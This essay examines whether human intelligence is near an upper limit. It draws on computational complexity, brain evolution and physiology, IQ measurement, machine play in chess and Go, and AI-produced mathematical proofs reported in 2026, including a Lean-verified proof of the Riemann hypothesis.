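The argument's larger weakness is that it assumes the method stays the same. Mathematicians have often found a way to avoid most of the search. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of the determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It is defined as a sum of products, and there can be more than six billion products for a table with 13 rows and columns. But Gaussian elimination, which simplifies the table row by row, gives the same answer in about 1,400 steps.

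The advantage of elimination grows quickly with the number of rows and columns. With 30 of each, there are about 2.7 × 10³² products, and a computer that worked out 10¹⁵ of them every second would need more than eight billion years. Elimination takes about 18,000 steps, so a student using it with a cheap calculator would finish before the computer.

Testing whether a 100-digit number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number up to its square root could take 10⁵⁰ divisions. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur published a method whose running time provably grows much more slowly than that of this division method, as a fixed power of the number of digits (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

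Chess players can also avoid most of the search. A standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If a program examines the best moves first, pruning roughly doubles how far ahead it can search with the same computing. With 10¹⁵ positions, it can search about 19 half-moves ahead instead of nine. Exhaustive search would need about 10¹⁵ times more computing to reach that depth. Many different orders of play also lead to the same position, so a program can store its results and reuse them. This is partly why Hutter could suggest that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, although such a player could never search every game.

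Methods have limits too, and some apply to every possible mind. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a method for multiplying two square tables of numbers that takes about n^2.25 steps for tables with n rows, compared with n³ for the method students learn. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new method takes about 1,000 times fewer steps, not counting overheads that may be large. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proved that no method in the same model of arithmetic can have an exponent below 2.25. A more intelligent mathematician could still reduce the overheads, but not the exponent.

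### P versus NP in late 2026

For many important problems, nobody knows whether a shortcut like Gaussian elimination exists. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, for example, but filling one in can be hard. If P equals NP, every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still unknown at the end of November 2026, though AI systems had settled several related questions over the previous year.

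One of these was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n statements that can each be true or false, and the task is to satisfy every condition on a list, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays at home". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed to solve it in the worst case must grow exponentially with n, whatever the method. Hundreds of later studies relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026, models built by OpenAI and Anthropic each proved it false. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said he was surprised at first, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

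The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than any fixed exponential but much faster than any fixed power of n. For 1,000 statements, ignoring constants, it is about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, more than Lloyd's limit for the universe. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, the result implies nothing about solving such puzzles in practice. Engineers already solve many puzzles with far more statements, because those that arise in practice often have patterns that a program can use. The refutation is still a good reason to be careful with limits that experts believe in but have not proved.

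On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a limit on computing the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers in the same way as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. They proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. This settled VP versus VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but does not by itself settle P versus NP.

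Accepting a nearly perfect answer does not always make a problem easier either. In October an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains that it makes many optimisation problems as hard as the hardest in NP, even if the answer only has to be slightly closer to the best than a standard method guarantees. Quantum computers do not get around these limits in general. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports a proof that they can be exponentially faster only on problems with some mathematical structure, at least when speed is measured by how often the computer looks at its input.

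Most of these results fit the common belief that P and NP are different. By late November Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away. Varun Kanade of Oxford was more cautious. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, he thought the proofs about the permanent might bring an answer closer but that researchers would probably need new approaches.

Neither answer to whether P equals NP would put people near the top of the scale. If P equals NP and the method is fast, a computer could find any reasonably short mathematical proof about as easily as it can check one, far surpassing any human mathematician. But Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof of P = NP need not provide a practical shortcut. A method that took n^1000 steps for an input of size n would need about 10³⁰¹ steps even when n is 2.

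If P and NP are different, no computer program can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP. The same limit applies to people if a computer could simulate a brain without slowing down too much. But the limit concerns the worst cases as problems become arbitrarily large. Someone planning a delivery route or designing a drug has one particular case to solve, and a machine with better methods might solve thousands of such cases that no person could.

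## Evidence from evolution, brains and differences between people

Physics allows far better hardware than the brain, but brains could still have reached their own limit. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that the brains of human ancestors have roughly tripled in size over the last 2.5 million years, starting from about the size of a chimpanzee's. If further growth would bring no benefit, humans may be close to the most intelligent animals that could evolve. Other explanations for why brains are not larger leave room for greater intelligence. For example, larger brains may have needed too much food, or evolution may not have had time to produce them.

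### Food, birth and heat

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, Douglas Fox's 2011 research review in Scientific American. An ancestor with a larger brain would have needed more food throughout life, and the extra intelligence may not have been worth it. That would explain why brains stopped growing, but it wouldn't show that a larger brain would work badly.

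Birth is another constraint on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also suits walking upright. Hofman doubts that this sets the limit, because he thinks the adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in development before and just after birth.

Heat does not seem to limit brain size much. The brain produces about 15 watts of heat in a well-insulated space, but blood carries the heat away, and a larger brain could have a stronger blood supply. Hofman cites calculations by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995) which suggest that heat and energy supply alone would not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

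### Why a bigger brain needs so much wiring

If every unit in a network of U units had its own fibre to every other unit, the network would need U(U − 1) fibres, which is 999,000 for 1,000 units and almost 4 million for 2,000. Brains need far fewer because they leave out most of the possible connections. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about 1,000 others, and that a signal needs only about two steps on average to get from one module to another.

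Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter, which consists mainly of long insulated fibres, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about a third in humans. On the trend Hofman found among monkeys and apes, a brain with twice the volume has about 2.4 times as much white matter but slightly less than twice as much grey matter, which contains the cells that do most of the computing. A primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the human size, would be half white matter.

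Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres. Scientific American reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. In a brain twice as wide as ours, signals would have twice as far to travel. To keep the delays the same, the fibres would have to be about four times as thick and would use about four times as much energy per unit of length.

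A brain could instead pack more neurons into the same space. Primates already do this unusually well. Humans have about 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms of brain, while a rodent with that many would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But neurons cannot shrink much further. They produce signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which random heat vibrations sometimes open by accident. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in fibres less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

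### How much room Hofman's limit leaves

As primate brains get larger, the cortex takes up a growing share of them. Hofman calculated that the parts below the cortex, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, would reach their greatest volume in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and would shrink in anything larger. He takes this as the size at which a brain reaches its maximum processing capacity. Other estimates that he discusses put the limits at different sizes:

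| Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | What the calculations suggest |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | A typical human brain today |
| 2,800 | Cochrane and colleagues' optimum; the openings for fibres into the folds of the cortex also reach their greatest area |
| 3,500 | Hofman's maximum processing capacity |
| 8,750 | The cortex and its wiring fill the whole brain |
| 14,000 or more | Heat and energy supply alone become a limit |

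Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but by his own figures modern humans have only about two thirds of the maximum processing capacity. Cochrane and colleagues put the human brain 20% to 30% below the optimum. On these estimates, the best brain of this type would process between 25% and 50% more information than ours. Neither calculation measures intelligence, so it is hard to say how much more intelligent a person with such a brain would be. Hofman also extrapolates to brains two and a half times as large as any primate's.

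Laughlin expects diminishing returns from putting more resources into the brain, and doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. This seems the better reading of the evidence, because the problems caused by wiring, delay and noise all grow gradually.

### A limit on neurons and a limit on minds

These calculations all concern brains built from neurons, and Hofman's also assumes that the brain keeps its present basic layout. He does not rule out new structures, but he sees no way to pass his limit through a series of small improvements.

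The biologist Heinrich Reichert told Scientific American that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, like someone building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can choose other parts. Computer chips involve a similar trade-off between size, energy and noise, and according to the article, transistors were expected to become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres. But a machine does not have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy a body gets from food. Its signals can also travel much faster than a nerve's, so a large size delays them less.

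Another argument in the article is that when separate lines of evolution arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic circuits in them for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. All these animals build their circuits from neurons, so the similarity is evidence about the best way to arrange neurons but little evidence about minds made of anything else.

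### Why more of an ability can make things worse

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why people have not already evolved to be smarter if greater intelligence is so useful. They argue that mental abilities involve trade-offs. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?*, Hills compares intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might have advantages, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

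Some trade-offs arise within a single task. Suppose a forager who spends t seconds at a bush collects a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and takes five seconds to reach the next bush. Leaving after one second brings in about 4.5 bushes' worth of berries a minute. Leaving after three seconds brings in 6.3, close to the best possible, while staying for ten brings in only 4.0. A drug that made foragers concentrate on each bush for longer would help those who leave too early and harm those who already leave at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite a trial of the stimulant modafinil in which only participants with lower IQs improved, which fits this pattern.

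Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, who had a seemingly unlimited memory but found faces hard to recognise because he remembered every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig think a "supermind" that is better at everything is extremely unlikely because of evolution.

Hills and Hertwig's argument about trade-offs is a good reason to be sceptical of simple drugs for making people smarter. It is a much weaker argument for a human ceiling, and they say themselves that trade-offs do not make the human mind optimal. A household with a fixed income has to spend less on food if it spends more on rent, but with a higher income it can spend more on both. Similarly, a mind with more memory and computing power could store every expression on a face and also have a separate system for recognising the person.

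Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* claims that natural intelligence has two hard ceilings, one of which keeps most animals at a fairly low level because their groups would otherwise become unstable. Even if this is correct, that ceiling would not apply to a machine that does not depend on a group to survive.

### When evolution leaves room for improvement

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) had already turned Hills and Hertwig's question into a test. Anyone who proposes an improvement to the human body or mind should explain why people have not already evolved it. If there is no good explanation, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updated the test and described three kinds of acceptable explanation.

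One is that conditions have changed. Extra brain growth before birth would once have required scarce food and made births more dangerous. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so the benefits of a larger brain might outweigh the drawbacks. Brain size and mental ability have a correlation of about 0.4 among people, so larger brains might help, but differences in size account for only about 16% of the differences in ability.

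Evolution may also have been unable to produce some improvements. No animal could have evolved a silicon chip, even if one would have been useful. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as an example, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, which may have kept it from disappearing. Other improvements need more time. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 230,000 years.

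The third explanation is that evolution favours traits that leave the most descendants, while people may value other traits, such as a talent for mathematics. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) list several reasons why evolution often favours intelligence only weakly. Clever animals may need more food or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment most of them die before they benefit from their ability to learn. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites.

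Not every proposal passes the test. For example, Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because nobody fully understands what sleep does. But a proposal to build a machine without the brain's main limits passes easily, because engineers don't have to use neurons, feed them or fit them through a birth canal, as evolution did. The test therefore removes one reason to believe in a human ceiling, which is that evolution would already have produced anything better, but it does not show that engineers can produce something better.

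### The first species to build a civilisation

In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom also argues that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were optimally adapted to it.

Suppose intelligence rises slowly over many generations and a species can start a civilisation once it passes some threshold. Culture then changes much faster than genes. Humans went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years, or fewer than 500 generations, while the mutation in the example above takes 9,200 generations. When the species looks back on its history, it will therefore be about as intelligent as it was when it passed the threshold.

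The weak point is the assumption that civilisation began soon after people became intelligent enough for it. People much like us lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Civilisation may also have needed something else, such as a stable climate or enough accumulated knowledge, and human intelligence could have risen well above the minimum before then. Even so, this history gives no reason to think that it reached a maximum.

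Bostrom's argument also does not show how much room there is above humans. Suppose starting a civilisation required an intelligence of 50 on some scale, humans had 51, and no evolved animal could exceed 52. His description would be accurate, but humans would still be very near the biological limit. The argument works best against the idea that humans must be near the top because no other animal on Earth is smarter.

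Another problem with that idea is that only a fairly intelligent species can ask where it ranks. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both, every species that asks the question finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. In both, humans would also probably find themselves ahead of all other animals, because the first species able to ask has no smarter neighbours. So humans outranking other animals on Earth is very little evidence of a ceiling.

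The same effect weakens some arguments against a ceiling. Hutter expected the rise in intelligence from worms to dogs to people to continue, but the last step had to happen for anyone to notice the pattern, and it could have been a rare accident. Octopuses, crows and elephants provide better evidence, because people could exist without them. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman argues that these animals' intelligence evolved relatively easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. He notes that the step from their level to human intelligence may still have been hard, and that the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. If the human step was very unlikely, evolution might rarely go further, but engineers would not have to use the same method.

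### From the brain's limits to better minds

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. The human brain has limited cells, energy and memory, slow signals and unreliable parts. Other possible minds need not have these constraints, so he thinks it very likely that some could reason and learn much better. He adds that mental ability varies among people and between species, and that machines have matched or passed people at particular tasks.

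Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Computers can also be as large as warehouses, and programs are much easier to copy or edit than brains.

But more or faster parts do not guarantee a better mind. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet Scientific American reports that cows are no smarter. Carlsmith's inference therefore also requires a program that can use the better hardware. The human brain is good evidence that at least one such program exists, provided a computer can run the brain's program, which would meet more deadlines if it ran faster.

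Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and remembering, not the ability to achieve goals. Someone who accepts his conclusion and uses Legg and Hutter's definition still has to show that these abilities lead to more success. They usually do, though less so in tasks that depend mostly on luck.

### What differences between people can show

Differences in intelligence between people support Carlsmith's conclusion less strongly than the brain's constraints do. People differ greatly in how fast they run, but we can't infer from this how fast a human could possibly run. We know humans are not the limit for running speed because cheetahs run faster, but no known animal provides similar evidence for intelligence as a whole.

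Differences between people can still show whether ability stops mattering near the top of the human range. *SRG 4* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, cites research by Robertson and colleagues which found that even among people in the top 1% for mathematical ability, differences in ability predicted later success at work. This counts against a plateau just below the best human performance. However, success at work depends partly on beating other people, so it could reward even a tiny advantage in ability.

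Genetic evidence suggests more directly that better human brains are possible. The guide cites an estimate that common genetic differences explain about half the variation in adults' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Suppose 1,000 independent genetic variants each raised ability by the same small amount, and everyone had a 50% chance of carrying each one. The average person would carry 500. Among eight billion people, the person with the most would carry only about 600, leaving 400 that could still be added.

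A person with all 1,000 would not necessarily be as far above today's most gifted people as the sum implies. The same calculation for height would eventually give people too tall for their hearts to cope. Variants that help separately may also interfere with each other, and the limits on wiring and noise would still apply. Still, it would be surprising if the best combination of human genes had already occurred by chance.

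### Change over time

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Over 50 years that adds up to 15 points, so an average scorer at the end of that period would have ranked in roughly the top sixth of the population at the start.

Fifty years is about two generations, so genetic change cannot explain much of the increase. Proposed causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead, and different causes may have mattered at different times. The Flynn effect shows that the average score in 1920 was not a biological limit. It is much weaker evidence about the best possible score, because a change like reducing children's exposure to lead only lets more of them reach what human brains could already do. *SRG 4* noted that the increase might be ending.

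Genetic change is slower and harder to interpret. Bostrom and colleagues cite evidence that new variants of genes involved in brain development appeared within the last 37,000 years and spread because natural selection favoured them. But a variant that affects the brain can spread for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

Geneticists can also extract DNA from ancient skeletons and count the variants that go with higher test scores or more years of schooling today. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported that such variants had become more common in western Eurasia over roughly the last 10,000 years. This trend may not reflect rising intelligence, because the method relies on data from people who went to modern schools. A variant might lead to more schooling by making a child more patient, and nobody knows what effect it had on a farmer 8,000 years ago. If the trend does reflect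 intelligence, it suggests that humans were still changing and had not settled at a maximum.

### Why no IQ score marks a ceiling

A rise in ability does not permanently raise the average IQ, because testers keep resetting the average to 100. Most modern tests also set the spread of scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score therefore gives someone's position among other people, and higher scores quickly become very rare if they follow the usual bell curve:

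| IQ | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion |

An IQ of 200 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Test designers could equally well have set the average at 500 instead of 100, and then the same two people might score 500 and 1,000 or 500 and 600, depending on the spread they used. Early tests for children did use a ratio of ages, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200, but this did not show that the child was twice as intelligent as other six-year-olds.

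The table also shows why testers cannot measure an IQ of 200 in the modern sense. They would need to compare someone with 76 billion people, about nine times the number alive today. This limit comes from the method and would be the same however intelligent the best possible mind was.

IQ scores rank people against each other, so they can't show how close human intelligence is to an upper limit. If everyone became able to solve problems twice as hard, testers would write harder questions and the average would still be 100. The scores would also look the same as they do now if the cleverest people were already as intelligent as any mind could be, because testers could still rank everyone else below them.

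## Measured comparisons of people and machines

Unlike an IQ test, a contest with a machine includes a competitor from outside the human range. If the rules decide who wins, people don't first have to agree on a general scale of intelligence. One clear win by a machine shows that people are not the limit in that environment, but it is much weaker evidence about other environments, so what each contest tested matters as much as who won.

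The earliest measurements come from games. Machines have invented logical proofs and beaten Go players of 9-dan, the highest professional rank. Prominent computer scientists once declared that no machine would ever do either, as Fox (2024) recalls in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.

### Counting mistakes in chess endings

For most tasks, nobody knows what the best possible result is. Chess endings are an exception, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program starts with all the positions in which one side is checkmated. If a player can reach one of these in a single move, the program marks the position as a win in one. It then marks a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a win in one. It repeats these two steps to find longer wins until no more positions qualify, and the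 rest are draws. The finished tables cover about 424 trillion positions.

In the late 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson used such a table to give his chess computer, Belle, a perfect defence with a rook against a queen. Players regarded this ending as a fairly easy win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against Belle within 50 moves. Perfect play would have won the rook in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win it in 50. He studied the ending, tried again from another position that also needed 31 moves, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

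Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used chess endgame tables to check moves from a very large number of games by amateurs and grandmasters. They counted a move as a blunder if it changed the result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw. Stronger players blundered less often, but even grandmasters blundered. The difficulty of the position, measured by the share of legal moves that were blunders, predicted mistakes better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

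These positions have only a few pieces, and experts have studied such endings for centuries, yet some of the wins in the tables are far beyond human play. One seven-piece position takes 549 moves to win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win with six pieces and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

An endgame table can only play chess endings, so it would have a negligible score on Legg and Hutter's scale. But comparing the best human players with the table shows that they often come close to perfect play in simple endings and fall far short of it in complicated ones.

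### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns to place stones on a board and try to surround more of it than their opponent. The game has far too many positions for a complete table, so one can only measure the human level by playing against something stronger. DeepMind built a series of programs called AlphaGo that made this possible. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave their ratings:

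| Version | Learned from human games? | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

These are Elo ratings, in which only the difference in points between two players matters. A player who is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games, which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master corresponds to 87%, close to the 89 games out of 100 that it won.

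AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and made random moves at first. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. Before each move in training, the program used these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, the program adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the search's moves and the actual result. The improved network then guided a better search, which provided better training examples. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, an early version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The version in the table trained for 40 days.

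AlphaGo Zero's advantage came largely from looking ahead. Without search, its final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional but well below the best. This fits Deutsch's view that machines can gain by being faster, although a person could never search that many continuations during a game.

The best human players at the time had ratings of about 3,600 on a similar scale. The rating formula implies that such a player would win about one game in 9,000 against AlphaGo Zero. This figure is an extrapolation, because AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs, not people. It could also be wrong because a player who beats a champion won't always beat everyone the champion can beat.

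*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any person. Ordinary amateurs could beat the trained program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program.

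This weakness is good evidence that Go programs are still far from perfect play. It gives little support to the idea that human ability is the upper limit in Go, because people played these programs for years without finding it until another program exposed it. But an agent's score depends on its opponents as well as its own ability, so "superhuman at Go" means superhuman against the opponents that people and programs usually face.

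### Human play had not peaked either

If any human skill had reached its limit by 2016, Go was a likely candidate, because professionals had studied it full time for centuries. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used a program stronger than any person to estimate the chance of winning after each of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They then compared each estimate with the chance of winning after the program's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better human decision.

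Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after programs like AlphaGo appeared. They also began to play more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

Part of the improvement might come from memorising the openings that programs play most often. A program also judged the moves, so players who copied a program's style could have scored slightly higher for the resemblance. Even so, earlier professionals had not reached the limit of the human brain, because their successors have the same kind of brain and make better moves, whether they worked them out or learned them. The earlier level was limited by what the profession knew, which nobody could tell from human games alone.

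### Whether learning from people caps a machine

Silver and colleagues trained one network to imitate professional Go players' moves and another only by having it play against itself. The self-taught network beat the imitator within 24 hours of starting to learn, although the imitator was better at predicting what a professional would do. This is an unusually direct test of how learning from people compares with learning without them. The comparison matters for today's AI models because most of them learn first from human writing, and a system that only copies people might never surpass them.

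AlphaGo Lee shows that learning from human examples need not do a program lasting harm. It began by imitating people, then improved by playing against itself, and beat Lee Sedol. It could improve this way because the rules of Go determine who won each game. A program that has this information can drop the human moves that don't work.

Even a program that only imitates people can perform somewhat better than they do. Suppose 40% of average players find the best move in a chess position and the other 60% split evenly among ten worse moves. A program that always plays the most common choice will play the best move every time, although most of the players it copies missed it. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports this effect in a model trained on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest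 probability. Training on games by players rated up to 1,500 gave no such gain. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but not those that most players share.

Human data can limit a machine that has nothing else to learn from, but this limit disappears where something other than human opinion can check the results. Mathematics has such a check, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can verify each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, an article from an investment firm, objects that science is different from Go, since part of a scientist's work is to decide what would count as progress. This is a reasonable objection to expecting the same success in every field, but it applies less to mathematical problems that people have already stated.

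### The mathematical results of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude, its AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

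On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says they also checked that the statement in Lean matched Riemann's and that the proof relied on no unproved assumptions. The proof extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Jonathan Keating of Oxford called "vastly more important".

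Someone who had treated the failure in August as a sign of what AI could not do would have been wrong within four months.

The Riemann proof was one of many. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

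Results on 372 of 4,000 problems are a success rate of only about 9%, but the problems were all open, meaning that people had solved none of them.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) is the most systematic count of such results. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and checks which of the top 100 have been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. The recent rate is at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

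The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty, but an AI company cannot raise its count by solving thousands of obscure problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a volunteer project whose large total needs more caution, because many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and agents sometimes proved a mistranslated statement instead of the original.

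The evidence suggests that counterexamples account for a minority of machines' successes, even though a fast computer can try many cases. They made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### What the proofs show about people

Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis together for about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain ideas, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A defender of human intelligence could credit the solution to a person with a powerful tool, but only by counting Claude as part of the person. If machines count as part of the people who use them, nothing those machines do could refute the claim that human intelligence is an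 upper limit. The pair clearly did better than people without such help, since generations of the best mathematicians had failed to solve the problem.

OpenAI's October release is clearer evidence about machines working alone. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that most of the solutions came from a single standard prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The model received no mathematical hints for individual problems. Credit is harder to assign for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI announced in September that its model had settled the problem, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

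The models also used a great deal of human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found this technique, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Keating similarly said that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients".

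In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools that Claude chose for its proof about the permanent, and he compares the moment to AlphaGo Zero. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the claim, and nobody can know what a mathematician might have thought of in another 50 years. Still, a machine can outperform people without using ideas that are closed to them, if it combines familiar ideas in ways that nobody managed in 167 years and so achieves a goal that people had not.

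People may yet understand the proof, which has already become much shorter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports versions of 300,000 and 76,000 lines, and says that leading mathematicians are starting to follow the argument. Understanding the proof would fit Deutsch's claim that people can grasp any explanation, but it would not make them as good as AI at finding it.

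Besides proving statements, mathematicians invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Researchers told Hindustan Times that it was still unclear whether AI could build new theories in this way. The 2026 results measure the ability to settle questions that people had already formulated, and AI is far ahead on that task.

Any test that uses only open problems is also biased, because it leaves out every problem that people have solved. A machine can do better than people on such a test but never worse. A machine that solved 32 famous open problems would get the same score in djbinder's count even if it failed half the exercises in a textbook. Finding out whether machines have gaps that people do not requires testing them on tasks that people have already done.

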